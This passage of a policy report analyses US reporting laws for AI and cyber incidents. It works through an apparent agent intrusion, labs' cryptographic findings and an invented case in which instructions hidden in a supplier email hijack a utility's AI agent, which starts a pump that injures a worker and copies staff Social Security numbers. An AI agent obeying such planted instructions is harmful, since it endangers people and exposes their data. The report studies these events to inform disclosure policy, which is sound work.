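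The SEC's rule did not apply to Anthropic when news of the intrusion broke, because its shares were not registered until three weeks later. If the same thing happened now, Anthropic would have to decide whether the intrusion was material, even though its purpose was research. Losing control of salary data and sales contacts is embarrassing, but probably not material for a company that had just raised $81.3 billion. Investors could already read about the intrusion when they bought the shares, and the price still rose on the first day of trading. If the agents had copied a model's weights, the intrusion would very likely have been material.

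The bug bounty dispute would matter most under CIRCIA. The law's proposed rule covers unauthorised access to private information through a supplier, which fairly describes what Cathedral did. But it also counts a bug bounty programme as a request for testing, so it would exclude an intrusion within the programme's rules. Anthropic and CISA would have to decide whether Cathedral's intrusion was within those rules, possibly within 72 hours.

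The state AI laws would not have required a report even if Cathedral had copied Claude's weights, because nobody was hurt.

The flaws were in other companies' products, and those companies' other customers may have been just as exposed. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI coding company Cognition, told reporters that connecting outside applications to corporate systems was already an enormous problem for everyone. Crónica Viva describes the software's purpose but does not name it, which gives attackers little to work with. A breach letter could reveal the name, because Anthropic would be as tempted to name its supplier as OneDigital was to name Drift.

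### The cryptographic weaknesses

The public learned in early December that models at OpenAI and Anthropic had found weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and stored data secret. The companies had already told the US government. According to Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026), the National Security Agency asked both companies to pause this research and limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency.

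On 5 December the companies published their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public, that they had restricted access to the findings, and that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause.

The labs chose to tell the government. No US deadline appears to have applied, because no incident had occurred. The state AI laws require a report only after one of four listed events, and a discovery is not among them. CIRCIA and Item 1.05 apply only when something has happened to an information system, and the breach laws apply only when somebody's data has been exposed. OpenAI has no registered shares, so Item 1.05 would not bind it anyway. Even China's two-day rule would not obviously have applied, since it covers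 flaws in a company's own product.

In this respect the case resembles EchoLeak, the Copilot flaw that Microsoft and the flaw's finder kept secret for months. But Microsoft could fix Copilot on its own. If a weakness affects a widely used encryption method, thousands of companies may have to replace it in their products, and someone has to tell them why. An embargo that lasts "until the fix" could then last for years, while more and more people learn the secret.

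The NSA's involvement also raises the problem that made China's reporting rule controversial, because the agency both protects government communications and gathers foreign intelligence. An unpublished way to break encryption is useful for both. CIRCIA's limits on how agencies may use reports would not cover a lab's private warning about a mathematical discovery. There is no public evidence that the NSA wants to exploit the findings, and its request is just as consistent with wanting to keep them from other countries.

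The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, supported careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research. She argued that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. The same reasoning led Project Zero and Anthropic to shorten their embargoes, and it seems at least as strong here, because another lab with a capable model could find the same weakness without any leak.

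If that happened, the reporting laws might not reveal it. They mostly rely on a company noticing an incident, and an attacker who decrypts intercepted messages on his own computer leaves no trace in the victim's systems.

The breach laws have a further gap, because they assume that encryption works. California generally requires notice only when a thief takes unencrypted information, or encrypted information along with the key. It treats data as encrypted if a generally accepted security method makes it unreadable. A method presumably remains generally accepted while its weakness is secret, so a company that lost encrypted medical records would see no reason to notify its patients, even if the thief could read the records. Unusually, the embargo could then prevent breach notices rather than be ended by them. Publishing the weakness could force companies to reconsider thefts they had already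 dismissed. If the labs are right that there is no immediate threat, this is only a problem for the future.

### Whether anyone filed a report with California

Public sources don't show whether Anthropic or OpenAI reported any of these events to Cal OES. Anthropic told the White House about the cases that involved government websites, and it notified each agency because its models had used that agency's website. Notifying those agencies is not the same as filing a report under SB 53.

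SB 53 probably did not require an incident report. A cautious developer might have filed one anyway, perhaps about the shortened links, but outsiders could not tell, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from the public-records law. It also exempts the quarterly summaries of catastrophic risk. Those summaries are a more natural place for Anthropic to have discussed how its models behaved in internal use, or for either lab to have mentioned what its models could do to encryption.

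For now, outsiders learn more from what developers publish voluntarily than from mandatory reports. Anthropic's October report contains far more than the "short and plain statement" SB 53 requires, and OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour in September, according to Fortune. The companies decide what to include in these accounts and when to publish them.

California's first annual summary, due from January 2027, may partly settle whether developers reported these events to Cal OES. A count of zero developer incident reports for 2026 would mean that nobody filed about them, but the totals are anonymised, so a count of one or two would not identify who filed.

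## One event under every deadline: duplicate and inconsistent filings

No real event has yet started every US deadline at once, so the following example is invented. It assumes that CIRCIA's rule is in force by April 2027, which is far from certain. Mascellino reported that the White House was still reviewing the rule in November 2026.

An AI developer sells an agent that runs on its frontier model, and some of the buyers are in New York and Illinois. A water utility in California uses the agent to read suppliers' emails and schedule repairs. Both companies are listed on US stock exchanges. On Monday 5 April 2027, a finder tells the developer that instructions hidden in an email can take over the agent, and the two agree on a 90-day embargo ending on 4 July.

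At 9:00 on Monday 26 April, the developer and the utility learn that attackers have used the flaw. The hijacked agent started a pump while a worker was repairing it, and the pump broke his hand. The agent also copied records containing the Social Security numbers of 1,200 staff, all Californians. The developer has no fix yet. On Friday 30 April the utility decides that the attack is material to its investors.

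| Due | Filing | Who owes it | Still due if nobody is hurt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 April, 9:00 | Warning to a suitable authority, if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Developer | No |
| 29 April, 9:00 | AI incident reports to New York and Illinois | Developer | No |
| 29 April, 9:00 | Cyber incident report to CISA | Utility | Yes |
| 6 May | Form 8-K for investors | Utility | Only if the attack is still material |
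| 11 May | AI incident report to California | Developer | No |
| 26 May | Breach notices to the staff | Utility | Yes |
| 10 June | Sample notice to California's Attorney General, if the utility notifies staff on 26 May | Utility | Yes |

Under the RAISE Act text published by the New York State Senate, the developer has to tell New York about an injury in California because the act covers any frontier model developed, deployed or operating even partly in New York, wherever the incident happens.

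The developer probably doesn't have to report to CISA, because the utility suffered the incident. But the developer must decide for itself whether the attack was material. If it also decided on 30 April that the attack was material, investors would get two filings on 6 May, from companies with different incentives in how they describe it.

If the attackers demanded money for the records and the utility paid, the U.S. Code's *Required reporting of certain cyber incidents* would also require it to tell CISA within 24 hours of paying. If it paid within the first 72 hours, it could combine the payment and incident reports. If the developer also sold the agent in Europe, its early warning under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act would be due on 27 April.

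Every deadline falls before the embargo ends on 4 July. The first formal reports are due 66 days before that date and the breach notices 39 days before. A finder who followed Anthropic's seven-day rule for exploited flaws would publish by 3 May, but this finder agrees to wait because there is no fix.

### The same attack without the injury

If the worker had been away when the pump started, the developer would not have to report anything to the three states. The 24-hour warning would not apply either, because it covers only critical safety incidents. The utility would still have to report to CISA, because the attackers reached private records through a supplier's product, and it would still have to send its staff breach notices. The SEC filing would be less certain, because investors might not care much about 1,200 staff records but might care that strangers could operate the pumps.

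The flaw is just as dangerous in this version, but the state offices set up to monitor frontier AI would receive no report of a working method for hijacking agents that control water pumps. Wei and Heim (2026), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, count near misses as incidents because they could have caused harm, but the state laws mostly do not.

The worker's luck does little to protect the embargo. The three state reports posed the least risk to it of any filing on the list, because they are short and exempt from public-records requests. The CISA report, the most detailed filing, is still due, and so are the breach notices, which any recipient can share.

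The state reports would also no longer be required, even with the injury, if the agent ran on a smaller model that did not count as a frontier model. According to the text at Counsel Stack, California encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving such models but does not require them to.

### Whether a hijacking is a loss of control

Even with the injury, the developer has to report to the states only if the hijacking counts as "loss of control of a frontier model". The other three categories don't fit because nobody accessed or changed the model's weights, the harm was far too small to count as a catastrophe, and the agent did not deceive its developer.

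The laws do not define loss of control. AI safety researchers often use the phrase for a system that acts against the wishes of everyone responsible for it. The hijacked agent was arguably never out of control, because the attackers controlled it. Wei and Heim distinguish safety, which protects people from an AI system, from security, which protects the system from people. A hijacking that breaks someone's hand is a failure of both, so this distinction does not settle whether it counts as loss of control.

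The wording gives some support to a broader reading. The definition of catastrophic risk refers to a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", which is something the model does, whereas "loss of control" happens to the people in charge, whatever the cause. The list of critical safety incidents also includes the theft of model weights, so the legislatures meant to cover more than models that misbehave on their own. The developer could reply that legislators explicitly covered attacks by outsiders when they wanted to, and limited that category to attacks on weights.

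The developer's better argument is that only the utility lost control. The utility lost control of its agent for a morning, but the developer could still have shut down the whole model. However, the laws cover any critical safety incident "pertaining to" a developer's frontier model, and they do not specify that the developer must be the one who loses control.

The federal guidance of October 2026 expressly excludes behaviour that an attacker directs. Officials may see hijackings as a separate problem, or they may have thought the term would cover hijackings without the exclusion. The guidance also came after all three state laws, so it is weak evidence of what the legislatures meant.

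The broader reading seems slightly better, because the New York legislature wanted officials to learn promptly of "ongoing and emerging risks to public safety". A court could easily disagree. A cautious developer would file, since the report can be brief and failing to file could bring a penalty of up to $1 million in each state. The developer could state in the report that it does not concede losing control of the model, which might matter if the injured worker sued and obtained the report.

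### Which filings are really duplicates

The table compares the rules behind the seven filings.

| | State AI laws | CIRCIA, as proposed | SEC Item 1.05 | California and New York breach laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One of four critical safety incidents | Reasonable belief that a substantial cyber incident has occurred | Decision that an incident is material | An unauthorised person acquires personal information; in New York, access is enough |
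| Recipient | State agency; in Illinois, also the Attorney General | CISA, which shares it with other federal agencies | Investors, through a public website | People affected and state officials |
| Contents | Date, reasons it qualifies, short statement; usually whether it involved internal use | Flaw, product, attackers' methods, traces of the attack, defences | Material nature, scope, timing and effects | Types of information taken; in California, a general description |
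| Public access | Exempt from state public-records requests | Exempt from federal and state requests | Open to anyone | Recipients can share it; California posts samples of larger notices |
| Protection in court | No special protection | Nobody can demand the report or use it as evidence, but the original records are available | None | None |
| Permitted delay | None | None | Attorney General can allow up to 120 days, and the SEC can allow more | Police request; in California, also finding the scope and restoring the system |

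Only the state AI reports are close duplicates. The same developer describes the same event under almost the same headings and sends the report to four offices, because Illinois requires two copies. California's report is due 12 days after the others, so a developer could save effort by sending California the same text in April, or wait and send a more accurate version.

The other filings overlap less than they seem to. CISA wants to know how the attack worked, investors want to know what it will cost, and the staff want to know whether someone has their Social Security numbers. A single document for all of them would either make the method of attack public or be of little use to CISA.

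### How public filings undo confidential ones

The utility's report to CISA contains the attackers' email and the version of the agent. CISA sends other water companies an anonymised warning on 3 May. To respect the embargo, CISA does not name the product and says only that text hidden in suppliers' emails can take over AI agents that schedule repairs.

On 6 May the utility tells investors in a filing that intruders misused "a third-party AI agent" and injured a worker. On 26 May the staff receive letters that name the developer, because the utility wants them to know its own network was not at fault. OneDigital named Drift for much the same reason.

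Anyone who reads all three documents now knows the method and the product, and that the attack works on real equipment. With a capable model to do the searching, that may well be enough to rebuild the attack, and the embargo has 39 days left. No single document revealed the flaw, and the utility and CISA both followed the law.

The public filing also weakens the bar on regulatory use. Once the utility has told investors about the injury, a state water regulator can learn of it from the SEC's website and act on it, though the regulator still could not use the CISA report as evidence.

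Delaying one filing does not delay the others. The utility has a fairly good case for asking the US Attorney General to delay its 8-K, because its attackers targeted a water supply through a flaw that had no patch. Two 30-day delays would move the filing from 6 May to 5 July, the day after the embargo ends. But the breach letters would still go out in May unless a law enforcement agency separately justified delaying them. If the utility obtained only the 8-K delay, its investors would learn of the attack from staff who had received the letters.

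The developer could tell the utility about the embargo on the first day and ask it to leave the developer's name out of the letters. But the utility may be too angry to agree once it learns that the developer had known about the flaw for three weeks.

### When the accounts stop matching

Investigators usually learn more after the first reports are due. In the invented case, both companies believe on 29 April that the attackers took over the agent on the morning of 26 April. On 5 May the investigators find that the attackers first got in on 2 April and also copied the records of 300 former staff.

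New York and Illinois now hold reports with the wrong date, while the report due to California on 11 May has the right one. The developer has, in good faith, given inconsistent accounts of one incident. It can amend the first two reports but does not have to. If New York had already forwarded its copy to another agency, that agency might never see the correction.

CIRCIA is stricter and requires the utility to promptly send CISA a supplemental report if the new facts are substantial, a term that the final rule has to explain. Under the SEC's rules, a company that lacks some of the required information when it files must say so, then amend the filing within four business days of getting it. The breach laws do not appear to require a corrected letter, though the 300 former staff would be entitled to their own letters.

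The new date also changes which company appears to be at fault. The attackers got in three days before the finder's report, so the developer can say it had no warning when the attack began. The utility failed to notice a hijacked agent for 24 days. The developer will probably emphasise 2 April, and may add that the utility should never have let the agent operate pumps. The utility will probably blame a defect in the product. The RAISE Act expressly lets a large developer argue that somebody else was responsible, so both accounts could appear in official filings without either company lying.

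The finder learns something important as well, if anyone thinks to pass it on. Attackers already knew of the flaw when the embargo began.

To keep the accounts more consistent, the developer could help write the utility's CISA report. The U.S. Code lets a service provider, a law firm or another third party submit the report, although the utility remains responsible for it. But the developer would then have a say in how the report described its own flaw.

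CISA would probably get the most accurate account, but hardly anyone could use it to check the others. If the utility told CISA that the attackers had been inside for 24 days and told investors only that it had detected an intrusion on 26 April, a shareholder could not demand the CISA report, and the SEC could not base a case on information it had only from that report. Both would need the original records, and CIRCIA helps by requiring the utility to preserve data about the incident.

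### The SEC's 2024 penalties

The SEC has already punished companies for understating an attack to investors. On 22 October 2024 it announced settlements with four technology companies hit by the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which hackers believed to be working for the Russian state put malware into widely used software. Security Affairs' *SEC fined 4 companies for misleading disclosures* lists penalties of $4 million for Unisys, $1 million for Avaya, $995,000 for Check Point and $990,000 for Mimecast.

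The SEC found that Unisys, Check Point, Avaya and Mimecast each knew of the intrusion and negligently minimised it. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb's *SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* describes two kinds of misleading statement. Unisys and Check Point kept describing the risk of a breach in general or hypothetical terms after they had suffered one. Avaya and Mimecast disclosed their breaches but left out details that the SEC thought investors needed.

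The second kind is more worrying for anyone protecting an embargo, because an embargo depends on leaving things out. In the invented case, Item 1.05's exception for technical detail should let the utility leave out how the attackers hid their instructions. But the utility could not safely describe the theft of 1,500 people's Social Security numbers as access to "certain records". In its next quarterly report, due around 10 May, the developer also should not warn that attackers "could" hijack its agents when it knows that some already have.

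*SEC Charges Four Companies With Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (2024), an SEC announcement reposted by the blogger Dissent, adds that Unisys lacked adequate disclosure controls. These procedures pass information from the people who discover a problem to the people who write the filings. A company with several filings due in a month especially needs them, because its security team may write to CISA while its lawyers write to investors.

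The penalties are an uncertain guide to future cases. Debevoise's *SEC Charges Four Companies for Misleading Cyber Disclosures* (2024) points out that the statements predate Item 1.05, but advises companies to treat the cases as the SEC's latest thinking. SEC commissioners Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda dissented, complaining that the agency was making rules through enforcement and relying on immaterial details, according to Fenwick's *The SEC is Cracking Down on Misleading Cybersecurity Disclosure*. The SEC now has a new chair and might not bring the same cases again, but shareholders could still sue.

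### Federal attempts to merge the reports

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found 48 federal rules from 27 agencies that require private companies to report cyber incidents (*Cybersecurity Regulations*, 2026). Financial services had 15 of them. GAO found cybersecurity rules in nine sectors, but water was not among them, so a bank whose agent had been hijacked could have to file far more reports than the invented water utility.

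GAO found 48 rules through keyword searches and warns that it may have missed some. It calls the rules only "potentially" duplicative because no single company is subject to all of them.

In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security tried to simplify incident reporting by recommending that agencies adopt a model definition of a reportable incident, with model deadlines and triggers. GAO told Congress in 2024 that the department had made eight recommendations in all and proposed three changes to the law. By May 2026 the department had not reported any progress on the recommendations. A forum of federal regulators that had discussed merging their rules has not been active since late 2024.

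CIRCIA's final rule may reduce duplicate and inconsistent filings if it aligns with existing requirements as closely as the National Cyber Director suggested in the Federal News Network report. But CIRCIA leaves other agencies' cybersecurity powers intact, so CISA cannot cancel their rules.

Companies dislike the present system. Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026) describes a three-hour panel that GAO held with six industry representatives in July 2026. One or two of those from financial services said that a company could have to report a single incident to the credit union regulator within 72 hours, to CISA within 24 to 72 hours, and to the SEC within four business days, under a different definition each time.

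This is good evidence that the deadlines conflict, but weak evidence of how much harm the conflict does. GAO chose the panel from organisations that had already commented on CIRCIA or on merging the rules. Wiley Connect's *GAO Confirms Cyber Reporting Burdens as CIRCIA Rules Loom* notes that companies had raised similar complaints in comments in 2023, so the panel may be repeating old objections more than adding new evidence. The panel also included no water company, though water groups made similar complaints to CISA in June.

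One panellist from the energy sector said that electricity companies have to protect sensitive information about the grid, while reporting rules require them to give regulators sensitive details of an incident. Anyone running an embargo would recognise this problem. Ampyx Cyber suspects that the details that make a report useful may be the ones the company has to protect. An earlier GAO panel, in September 2025, asked for standard terms and for the government to keep shared cybersecurity information confidential. For an embargo, that confidentiality matters more than the number of forms.

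The electricity industry already has a small example of a shared form. Companies can use an Energy Department form to make reports under a separate grid security standard. This reduces some duplicate data entry, but each regime still has its own reporting threshold. Companies made only 16 reports under the standard in its first four years, and none described an incident serious enough to be reportable under the standard's own definition.

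Federal reform would not change much in the hypothetical case, because only two of the seven filings are federal and those two have different readers. GAO looked only at federal rules, as CyberScoop noted.

### What CIRCIA's exception would cost

Under CIRCIA, a company need not report to CISA if a law, regulation or contract already requires it to report substantially similar information to another federal agency within a substantially similar time, and CISA has an agreement with that agency. Later updates must meet the same conditions.

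The utility could not use its SEC filing to qualify for the exception. An 8-K does not have to describe the flaw or the attackers' methods, and the utility's is due a week after the CISA report. Reports to the states do not count either, because the exception covers only reports to another federal agency. The exception is more likely to help banks, and GAO notes that CISA intends to explore a single report for the financial sector.

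A company that uses the exception may give up some legal protections. CISA would still get the report within a day, under the U.S. Code's *Federal sharing of incident reports* (2022). But most of CIRCIA's protections cover reports that a company submits to CISA, and the regulatory-use bar covers information obtained through "reporting directly to the Agency". A bank that reported only to its own regulator would avoid filing a second report, but it would have given the facts to the body most likely to act on them, and it might lose the bar on using the report in court.

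Wei and Heim's study of nine safety-critical industries suggests that this conflict is common. They found that few systems are designed both to learn from incidents and to hold companies responsible, because fear of punishment discourages candour. They suggest that governments may need a separate system for each purpose. In aviation, for example, NASA runs a voluntary reporting scheme for the regulator, and people trust it partly because NASA cannot punish airlines. CISA could play a similar role for cyber incidents, but only if its reports stay separate from the regulators' own.

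### If the states accepted reports to CISA

CIRCIA would be a poor federal standard for the three states to accept in place of their own reporting rules. In the hypothetical case, the utility files with CISA, and the developer has no CISA report of its own to rely on. The developer could argue that it had complied with CIRCIA by filing nothing, and the states would then hear nothing from it about the injury.

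California and New York also require that any standard they accept be "intended to assess, detect, or mitigate the catastrophic risk". Congress wrote CIRCIA for attacks on critical infrastructure, some of which could be catastrophic, but did not have frontier models in mind. A state would have to interpret the condition very broadly to accept CIRCIA.

If a state did so anyway, the regulatory-use bar would probably no longer apply to it, because the bar exempts governments that accept CISA reports. Complying with CIRCIA means reporting to CISA, so it would seem a weak reply for the state to say that it had accepted a standard and never mentioned where reports go.

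The scope of the exception is less clear. Read literally, the U.S. Code applies it whenever the government allows such reports, even if the company in question did not use the arrangement. California might then be free to use the water utility's report against the utility, which had gained nothing from a rule written for AI developers. A court would more likely limit the exception to companies that had used the arrangement, but the utility's lawyers could not be sure.

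Lifting the bar would do less damage than it might seem to, because CIRCIA separately keeps reports out of evidence in courts and before regulators, with no exception for states that accept CISA reports. California could use what it learned from a report to open an investigation, but it would need other evidence to prove its case.

The copy that New York requires would be fairly safe from public-records requests, because both New York's exemption and CIRCIA's should cover it.

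New York's copy would also fall outside the regulatory-use bar, since it came directly from the developer. The report should still be inadmissible in court because the developer had submitted it to CISA. But a draft written for both CISA and New York would fail CIRCIA's "sole purpose" test, so an injured worker's lawyer could ask for it. This is another reason for a developer to write New York a separate, shorter report.

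The three states could reduce the real duplication without any of this. They already require almost the same information, and California and New York can each design their own reporting form. If all three used the same form, the developer could fill it in once on 29 April and send the same correction to every state when the date changed on 5 May.
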